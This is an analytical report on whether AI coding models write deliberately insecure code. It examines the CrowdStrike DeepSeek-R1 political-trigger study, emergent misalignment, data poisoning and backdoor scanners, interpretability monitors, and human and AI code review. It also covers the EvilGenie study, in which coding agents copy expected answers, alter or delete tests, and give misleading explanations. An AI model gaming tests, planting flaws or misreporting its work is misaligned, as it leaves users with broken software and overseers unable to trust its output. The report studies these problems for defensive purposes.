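DeepSeek has published R1's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so CrowdStrike could run the model without any filters that DeepSeek might add to its own app. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as cryptography and database access. Each prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and most added a phrase about the customer that was irrelevant to the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers sent each task five times with each of the 121 variants of this wording, which produced 30,250 responses from each model.

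With no added phrase in the prompt, 19% of R1's responses contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. This is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50%.

CrowdStrike also gives two examples. When asked for code to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program and produced invalid PHP, yet its response described the code as following "PayPal's best practices". Without the Tibet phrase, its answer was secure. In the second example, R1 built a web app for a Uyghur group that stored passwords safely but never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. This is the same flaw as in the message-board example, on a larger scale. Every repeat of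 that request produced severe flaws, while a football fan club's website had milder ones. But the Uyghur prompt combined several sensitive phrases, and CrowdStrike chose both examples as illustrations, so they can't show how often such failures happen.

### The AI judge

CrowdStrike had too many responses to score by hand, so it had a language model rate each one from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person then rated 85 randomly chosen responses on the same scale. The model correctly classified 91% of these as vulnerable or not vulnerable, with an F1 of 0.89, so it made about eight mistakes.

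Mistakes at this rate don't have to create a false gap. If the judge errs equally often whatever the phrase, the measured gap is

$$(t - f) \times \text{true gap}$$

where $t$ is its true positive rate and $f$ its false positive rate. With rates of 90% and 9%, for example, a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 8.

It would be a bigger problem if the judge scored some variants more harshly than others. This could happen if a comment or variable name in the program mentioned Tibet and that affected the score. The 85 hand-scored responses can't rule this out, because there are fewer than one per variant.

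### How strong is the Tibet result?

Each variant had 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many responses the 19% baseline rests on. Its list of phrases yields exactly 121 combinations if the prompt with no phrase counts as one of them, so the baseline probably had 250 responses too. The standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance, is then

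$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250} + \frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250}} \approx 0.0375$$

The gap of 0.082 is about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. That would pass the usual 5% significance test if CrowdStrike had planned only this comparison.

However, even if no phrase had any effect, about six of the 121 comparisons would pass the 5% test by chance. If every variant had a true rate of 19%, the highest measured rate among them would typically be about 25%, not far below 27.2%. CrowdStrike says several phrases had a statistically significant effect, but it doesn't name the test, say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons, or list the rate for each variant. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects the company reported its most striking results.

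CrowdStrike used the same 50 tasks for every variant. If R1 nearly always failed some of them and nearly always passed others, the rates would vary less by chance than the formula implies, and the 8.2-point gap would be stronger evidence than it looks.

CrowdStrike also has the data for a much better test. It combined Tibet with eleven kinds of organisation or setting and also used it alone, so 12 variants mention Tibet, with 3,000 responses in total. Another 3,000 responses cover the same 12 settings with no place or group. With two samples of that size, even a gap of three percentage points would be nearly three standard errors. Publishing the two totals would remove most of the doubt about whether the difference is due to chance.

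It would also separate the effect of Tibet from the effect of the industrial control system, since the prompts for the 19% baseline mention neither. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems, from figures that CrowdStrike released two months earlier. If that rate comes from the same data, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 points, or about 1.1 standard errors.

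The earlier figures also include a flaw rate of 42.1% for projects for the Islamic State, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But R1 refused 61% of the Islamic State requests and 45% of those for Falun Gong. The flaw rates for these groups therefore cover only the tasks R1 agreed to do, which may have been harder or easier than the full set.

CrowdStrike sells security products, and its post ends with an offer to try them, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The post also gives no flaw rates for Western models when prompts include the sensitive phrases, although the company tested some of these models, so readers can't tell whether they react the same way.

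### Similar tests on other models

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes the most direct attempt to repeat the result, which failed. One of several approaches put a fictional company with Falun Gong ties in the prompt. gersonkroiz warns that flaws in the approach may explain the failure, because CrowdStrike left out many details and the experimenters had no background in security. In one experiment, the AI judge rated 85% of the programs vulnerable even without a sensitive phrase, which left little room for an increase.

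Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested five newer models with nearly the same prompts. When the customer was a US federal agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It stayed the same for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude Opus 4.6, the only American model. According to the technical appendix, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities. Those were spread over five models, eight tasks and 27 phrases, so the smaller changes may well be noise. Booz Allen works for the US government, and in the report it calls for a ban on these Chinese models in government systems and promotes its own testing platform.

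Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes a stricter test by the company Hirundo. Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service 190 times for each named customer, changing only the customer. It then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits. It counted an app as hackable only if an attack worked, so the result doesn't depend on an AI judge's opinion.

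The apps were hackable 70% of the time for a US defence contractor and 59% of the time for a Chinese one, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). By the same formula as before, this gap is about 2.3 standard errors, barely more than CrowdStrike's. But Hirundo compared only a few customers, so its gap is less likely to be due to chance. However, it chose the task because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial of eleven tasks, so the effect may be weaker or absent elsewhere. Hirundo publishes a modified version of the model as a remedy, and nobody outside the company had repeated the test by the start of November 2026.

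Phrases without political meaning seem to matter less. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) gave nine tasks to six models, including R1, with and without details about an industry such as healthcare or nuclear power. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) varied the user's nationality, gender and experience across more than 35,000 programs by two models and found no systematic pattern in security flaws. But their tasks were algorithmic puzzles, which offer few opportunities for such flaws.

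| Test | Model | Change in the prompt | Flawed before | Flawed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1 | No customer to industrial control system in Tibet | 19% | 27.2% |
| Luria | Qwen3-Coder | Chinese to US defence contractor | 59% | 70% |
| Luria, prompts that ask for secure code | Qwen3-Coder | Neutral customer to US defence contractor | 59% | 74% |
| Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran | Six models | No industry to one of eight industries | 14.0% | 11.4% |

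The small drop in the last row could easily be due to chance. But for any single industry, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about nine points or more, so it could have missed one as large as CrowdStrike's. R1 also returned code for only 43% of the prompts.

The evidence is therefore better for Qwen3-Coder than for R1, because two companies found an effect in Qwen3-Coder by different methods, though both had something to gain from finding one.

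### What a higher rate says about one program

If CrowdStrike's two rates are exactly right, 272 of 1,000 programs written with the Tibet phrase would be vulnerable. About 190 of those, or 70%, would be expected without the phrase, and nothing in the code distinguishes them from the other 82.

A vulnerability in a single program is just as weak as evidence of what the prompt said. Suppose a reviewer has one vulnerable program and thinks it equally likely that the prompt did or didn't mention Tibet. The vulnerability multiplies the odds that it did by 27.2/19, or 1.43, which raises the probability from 50% to only 59%.

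A tester who can rerun the model can detect a gap of this size much more easily. About 410 responses to each version of the prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Correcting for 121 comparisons raises the number to about 1,000 per version, which is still practical.

But the tester has to guess which phrases matter. CrowdStrike tried Tibet because the Chinese government's sensitivities are well known. If the flaw rate depended on an obscure product name, nobody would notice unless they happened to test that name. Once a team knows about a harmful phrase, it can avoid the phrase in its prompts or change models, but it still has to find the flaws in the code it already has.

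### Emergent misalignment as an explanation

If a phrase does raise the flaw rate, the rate alone doesn't show why. Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws in its tests are intentional. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggests that the effect is an accident of training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. Such a word in a coding prompt may then make the model behave badly in general, including by writing worse code.

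This is called emergent misalignment, where training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in others. The term comes from a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues (Willison, 2025, quotes the paper's abstract). They took models that already worked normally and trained them further on about 6,000 examples of insecure code that gave users no warning of the flaws. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. When asked for three philosophical thoughts, one model wrote that AIs should rule the world (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025).

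Other researchers have found the effect elsewhere. Ed and Anna, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in three families of models using new training data. Their models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, compared with 6% in earlier work. A talk called *Emergent Misalignment* reports a stronger effect in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, the model the team originally tested. The effect does not always appear, however. In *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, xplorer1 trained one of the models from the original experiment with the published settings but a training method that uses fewer computing resources. The resulting model answered with code rather than showing bad intentions.

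CrowdStrike's explanation requires the opposite effect, in which political training would have led R1 to write insecure code. If a model represents insecure code and hostile opinions as bad behaviour, each might lead to the other, but these experiments tested only whether training on insecure code leads to hostile opinions.

Hirundo's work comes closer to testing the explanation. The company trained Qwen3-Coder further to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the three gaps it had found were no longer statistically significant. This would be expected if the political training had caused the gaps, but further training can change a model in many ways. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that the modified model still showed a significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral customer in another comparison.

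A model's written reasoning could provide more direct evidence of intent. CrowdStrike found that R1's reasoning sometimes called Falun Gong "a sensitive group" and planned the whole program anyway, after which R1 refused to write it. This helps explain the refusals but not the flaws. Booz Allen describes a case in which MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against military work in its reasoning, then wrote the requested code with more faults than usual. This is evidence that the model was aware of the rule when it wrote the code, but not that it decided to write bad code.

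### Examining the model instead of its code

A flaw in a model can also be deliberate. In a poisoning attack, someone slips examples of insecure code into a model's training data so that it learns to suggest a particular vulnerable line. In the backdoor version, the model suggests that line only when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Varying the customer in the prompt would probably miss such a trigger, because the tester doesn't know what it is.

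Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, present a scanner called CodeScan that doesn't need the trigger. It relies on the fact that a poisoned model has learned one particular piece of bad code very well:

1. The tester chooses a type of flaw and collects harmless, unfinished programs in which it could occur.
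2. CodeScan adds one token to the end of each program and has the model continue from there. It repeats this for many different tokens.
3. It compares the syntax trees of the continuations, ignoring details such as variable names, and looks for a structure that keeps recurring across different programs.
4. A language model checks whether the recurring structure contains the chosen flaw. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned.

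An older scanner, BAIT, compares exact tokens, which works badly on code because the same flaw can appear with different names, while harmless code is often repetitive. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the first token of the planted code, it recovered the rest in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models. CodeScan was more than 97% accurate on 117 models, across four kinds of attack and three types of flaw.

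Scanning models instead of code changes avoids much of the base-rate problem. A team that scans three models once each can get at most three false alarms, while checking every code change could produce thousands. But CodeScan was tested on models that researchers had poisoned for the test, and the tester has to name the type of flaw in advance. CodeScan would also be unlikely to detect the modest rise in flaws across many kinds of task that CrowdStrike reported, because it looks for one piece of bad code that keeps returning.

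Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified patterns of activity in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models that are associated with answers favouring the Chinese government. Strengthening one pattern made a model describe Hong Kong as "an inalienable part of China". The paper studied political answers rather than code, but a similar method could test CrowdStrike's explanation. If the same pattern becomes active when a coding prompt mentions Tibet, and suppressing it makes the code safer, the political training is probably responsible for the flaws.

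Anthropic already uses this kind of evidence to monitor its models in use. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is going better. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of Anthropic's monitors, though the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

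Unlike CrowdStrike's method, a monitor of this kind could in principle provide evidence about a single program. If a model left the check out of the message board, its internal activity might show whether it did so by mistake or on purpose, even though the code would be the same. However, the monitor has to run while the model is writing and needs access to the model's internals, so a reviewer who receives only the finished code can't use it.

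## Looking for the flaw itself: tests, human reviewers and AI reviewers

A reviewer can also ignore who wrote a program and check whether it works safely. AI models have become very good at this. By November 2026, one company's models had reported almost 38,000 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, and more than nine in ten of those that people had checked were real. It is less clear how many flaws AI reviewers miss and how well they tell harmful flaws from harmless ones. There is very little evidence that they can tell whether a flaw was deliberate.

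### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Programmers usually test a program by giving it an input and comparing the output with the right answer. Suppose a model has to write a program that adds up any list of numbers, and one test uses 2, 3 and 5. A program that prints 10 whenever it receives that list will pass the test even if it can't add. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking, because the model earns the reward (a passed test) without solving the task.

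*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured how often coding agents do this and which methods catch them. The study used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. An agent had ten minutes per problem in a folder that held the problem, a solution file, most of the tests and the script that ran them. It could read and change every file, so it could copy the expected answers or alter the tests. The researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, and didn't tell the agent.

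Nine of the problems had unfair tests, which rejected some correct answers or contradicted the instructions. This table covers the other 145:

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Answers copied into the program | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Tests altered | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
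| Heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Tests deleted after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

A heuristic here is a partial method that works on many of the tests but doesn't solve the problem in general, such as a program that handles small cases correctly and answers 0 for all large ones.

Agents copied answers in 4 of 435 attempts at the fair problems and in 9 of 27 attempts at the unfair ones. In a separate set-up, the researchers tested ten models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They found no clear trend in cheating over time, although Anthropic's newer reasoning models cheated less than its older ones.

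### How well each method caught it

Gabor and colleagues compared three automatic methods. The first uses hidden tests, which should expose a program that passes the visible tests only because it contains their answers. The second checks for changes to the test files. The third is an AI judge, a language model that receives the problem and the finished program and decides whether the solution is genuine.

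| Method | Honest attempts flagged | Known hacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 4 | 7 of 14 |
| Check for changed test files | 5 | 13 of 14 |
| GPT-5 as judge (Codex and Claude Code only) | 3 | 2 of 11 |

The hidden tests score poorly in this table, which measures only how well they detect cheating. The four honest programs they flagged did have real faults, since each was too slow or mishandled an unusual case. On the fair problems, 12 programs known to be faulty passed every visible test, and the hidden tests exposed nine of them. The other three were heuristics written by Claude Code.

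The file check had the opposite weakness, because it found misbehaviour but no faulty programs. It flagged only Gemini CLI, which altered the test script once and deleted it five times after passing. Gemini's solution was correct in all six cases. The researchers attributed the deletions to training that taught the model to clean up its own test files.

The AI judge was the best of the three methods at recognising cheating. GPT-5 had a false positive rate of about 1% and made five mistakes, four of them on the unfair problems. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did slightly better, with four mistakes each, all on the unfair problems. (The paper gives the number of hacks as 12, but its counts for every judge add up to 11.) All three models caught every hack on the fair problems, but there were only four to catch. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, missed all four.

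The study has no error rate for human review, because the researchers used it to settle the doubtful cases. They read 27 submissions closely and spot-checked some of the rest. A hack that no automatic method flagged would probably have counted as honest, so the true miss rates could be higher.

Contest problems are also easy to judge, because they are short and have one clear goal. Gabor and colleagues compare their result with the 4.6% false positive rate of the judge used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models on longer tasks. They also cite *ImpossibleBench*, in which AI judges did much worse on changes to real repositories than on contest problems.

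### Is gaming a test sabotage?

A program rarely contains the answer to a particular test by accident, so copied answers are evidence of intent, which the missing check on the message board was not. But sabotage must also be intended to go unnoticed or look like a mistake, and there is little sign of that here. The agents were more likely trying to pass the tests than to harm the program's users. "Deliberate shortcut" seems a fairer description than "deliberate flaw", though a team that trusted the tests would still end up with a broken program.

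Even when they could examine the whole folder, the researchers found some cases hard to classify. One program calculated the right answer and then adjusted the number of decimal places to match each test. GPT-5 called this reward hacking, but the researchers disagreed. In another case, Gemini CLI altered the test script and gave an innocent-sounding explanation in its written reasoning, that there was a problem with how the script handled input and output. The researchers counted this as a hack because the change also removed the time limit.

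Heuristics are harder still, because an honest programmer who ran out of time might submit the same partial solution as a best effort. The honest and dishonest submissions would differ in whether the author admitted that the program was incomplete, and that admission might be in a message rather than in the code.

### What people miss

Human reviewers often overlook security flaws unless somebody asks them to look. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, had 150 people, most of them experienced developers, review a change to a Java program with two planted flaws. One wrote sensitive personal data to a log. The other protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four sets of instructions:

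| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged data | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a checklist made for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper gives the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.) With the instruction to look for security problems, the detection rate across both flaws rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times. The paper's summary says the instruction made detection eight times as probable, but it was the odds that were about eight times as high.

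The checklists added no measurable benefit. Only one person who had not been told to consider security found the logged data, and that person worked at a bank that regularly sent warnings about this mistake. Others said they had concentrated on structure or readability. This seems to be normal, since most of the developers Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed and surveyed did not immediately mention security when describing how they review code.

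Adding a sentence of instruction takes almost no effort, so the result is encouraging, but it may overstate the benefit in daily work. Participants who hear that the researchers care about security may guess that there is a flaw to find, and developers who see the same reminder with every change may stop noticing it.

The type of flaw also matters. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people a program that let employees buy extra days of holiday. One version was open to SQL injection, which many programmers know from textbooks. The other never checked whether the number of days was negative, so an employee could buy minus five days and receive money.

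| Flaw | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after a warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Missing check for negative numbers | 66 | 14 | 7 | 45 |

People knew from the warning that the code had a vulnerability, but not what kind or where. The change was about 145 lines long, and two-thirds of those whose version had the missing check still didn't find it. This is the closest we have to a measurement of how reviewers would do on the message board, and it suggests that suspicion alone would not have been enough.

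Reviewers can miss vulnerabilities even when they are looking only for security flaws. A Berkeley dissertation, *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, describes an experiment in which 30 hired reviewers examined a web application purely for security. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, and nobody found them all. Results varied widely among reviewers, but neither experience nor education explained the difference. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

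Detection rates are hard to measure outside experiments because nobody knows how many flaws reviewers missed. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) found 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests in ten open-source projects. It concluded that reviewers can catch common types of vulnerability, but these counts do not show how often reviewers miss them.

### The first AI critics

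OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). To get code with known bugs, the researchers paid programmers to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. Other programmers, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, reviewed the altered code without help. They spent about 50 minutes on each answer, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs.

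People preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opened only files inside a permitted folder. The function checked only whether the file's path began with the folder's name, and CriticGPT flagged that a file in a folder with a similar name would pass.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial points more often than people did. Longer lists of complaints were more likely to include the real bug, but also false ones, much as with the 30 human reviewers. Programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

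The pieces of code were short, and the researchers did not test bugs spread across several files. They also judged that CriticGPT was not good enough at finding bugs to change software security in general, though the best models were good enough two years later.

### Finding vulnerabilities in real software

At the start of 2025, models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark. In 2026 they found over 85%, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

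The largest published results on real projects come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. The first announcements did not say how often the model flagged sound code, and Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) complained in April that nobody outside Anthropic knew this rate.

A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) supplied a partial answer. The model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those:

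| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical in severity | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

By 2 November, people had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 vulnerability candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Since late August, the number of confirmed reports had grown by 1,433 but the number of reviewed reports by only 1,368, so new reviews can't explain all of the new confirmations. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, questions how Anthropic counts the 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn reports. About five in six candidates had not been reviewed, and these may be of lower quality than the rest.

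AI reviewers did much worse in other tests. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) asked leading models whether single functions were vulnerable, and they wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 65% of all the functions, although the published scores suggest that only about half were vulnerable. The paper promotes its own specialised model, which wrongly flagged 9.7% of the harmless functions.

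These figures don't contradict Anthropic's 9.4%, which is the share of *alarms* that were false, while the 15% to 46% is the share of *harmless functions* that set off an alarm. Since flaws are rare in real projects, Mythos Preview must have wrongly flagged only a tiny share of the code it read.

Those models also saw only one function at a time, while Anthropic's software lets the model map the whole project and sort through its findings before reporting them. But access to a whole project is not enough by itself. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested AI-based detectors on large real projects and found high rates of false alarms, though traditional tools often produced many more warnings, most of them false.

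### How much the models overlook

Checking a model's reports shows how many are wrong, but not how many flaws the model missed. Comparing them with other models' reports on the same code gives some indication. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a comparison in which the security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and false positives, 121 possible issues remained. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by exactly two, and the other 100 by only one model each.

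Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from a similar overlap, by catching fish twice and counting how many turn up both times. If one reviewer finds $n_1$ flaws, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ are the same, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Echo's models found about 48 issues each on average, and any two of them shared about 8. If the three found similar numbers, the formula gives a total of roughly 300, so each model found about a sixth of the issues and all three together found well under half. This is a rough estimate because the formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the models search independently. The true total is lower if the models simply specialise in different kinds of flaw, and higher if some flaws are hard for all of them to find.

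Mozilla's developers fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 after a search with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as they had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Many of the 271 were probably already in the code when the older model searched it. A clean report from a good AI reviewer is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe.

### Harmful or harmless

A real flaw may do little damage, and reviewers with limited time need to know which ones to fix first. Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than at judging how serious they were. In the May figures, it had rated all 1,752 checked reports as high or critical severity, and people agreed with that rating for 69% of the reports that proved to be real.

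The people who maintain a program may have stricter standards than outside reviewers. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. These reports came from a newer service in which maintainers do more of the checking themselves, so the rejection rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 94.2%. The rejections do show that a maintainer can still have a lot to decide after receiving a model's report.

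An AI reviewer can save people from searching for flaws, but somebody still has to verify and repair what it finds, and that work has become the main obstacle. Anthropic estimated in May that a patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. By November, Anthropic's public list showed only 217 findings as fixed.

### Recognising intent

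None of these vulnerability searches tried to determine whether anyone had planted a flaw. OpenAI came closest in its work on critics, when it trained models to distinguish code with an inserted bug from unaltered code. Small models struggled even when half of the examples had inserted bugs, but larger models did steadily better.

A classifier could succeed at this task without recognising intent. The unaltered code could contain ChatGPT's own mistakes, and McAleese and colleagues note that the inserted bugs were quite different from those. The classifier might therefore learn which kinds of bug the paid programmers preferred, or only whether the code worked. To test whether it recognises intent, researchers would need planted and accidental flaws of the same kind, in similar code.

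Reviewers can find a planted flaw without knowing it was planted, as CriticGPT did. But they do worse when whoever wrote the code is trying to mislead them. OpenAI's programmers tested their bugs against a critic and aimed for bugs it sometimes missed, which made them noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find.

In EvilGenie, people could sometimes judge an agent's purpose because they knew the exact task, had the tests and could see which files the agent had changed. For Gemini CLI's altered script, they also had the agent's written reasoning, but they still had to make a judgement call. A reviewer of an ordinary pull request may have only the code and a short description.
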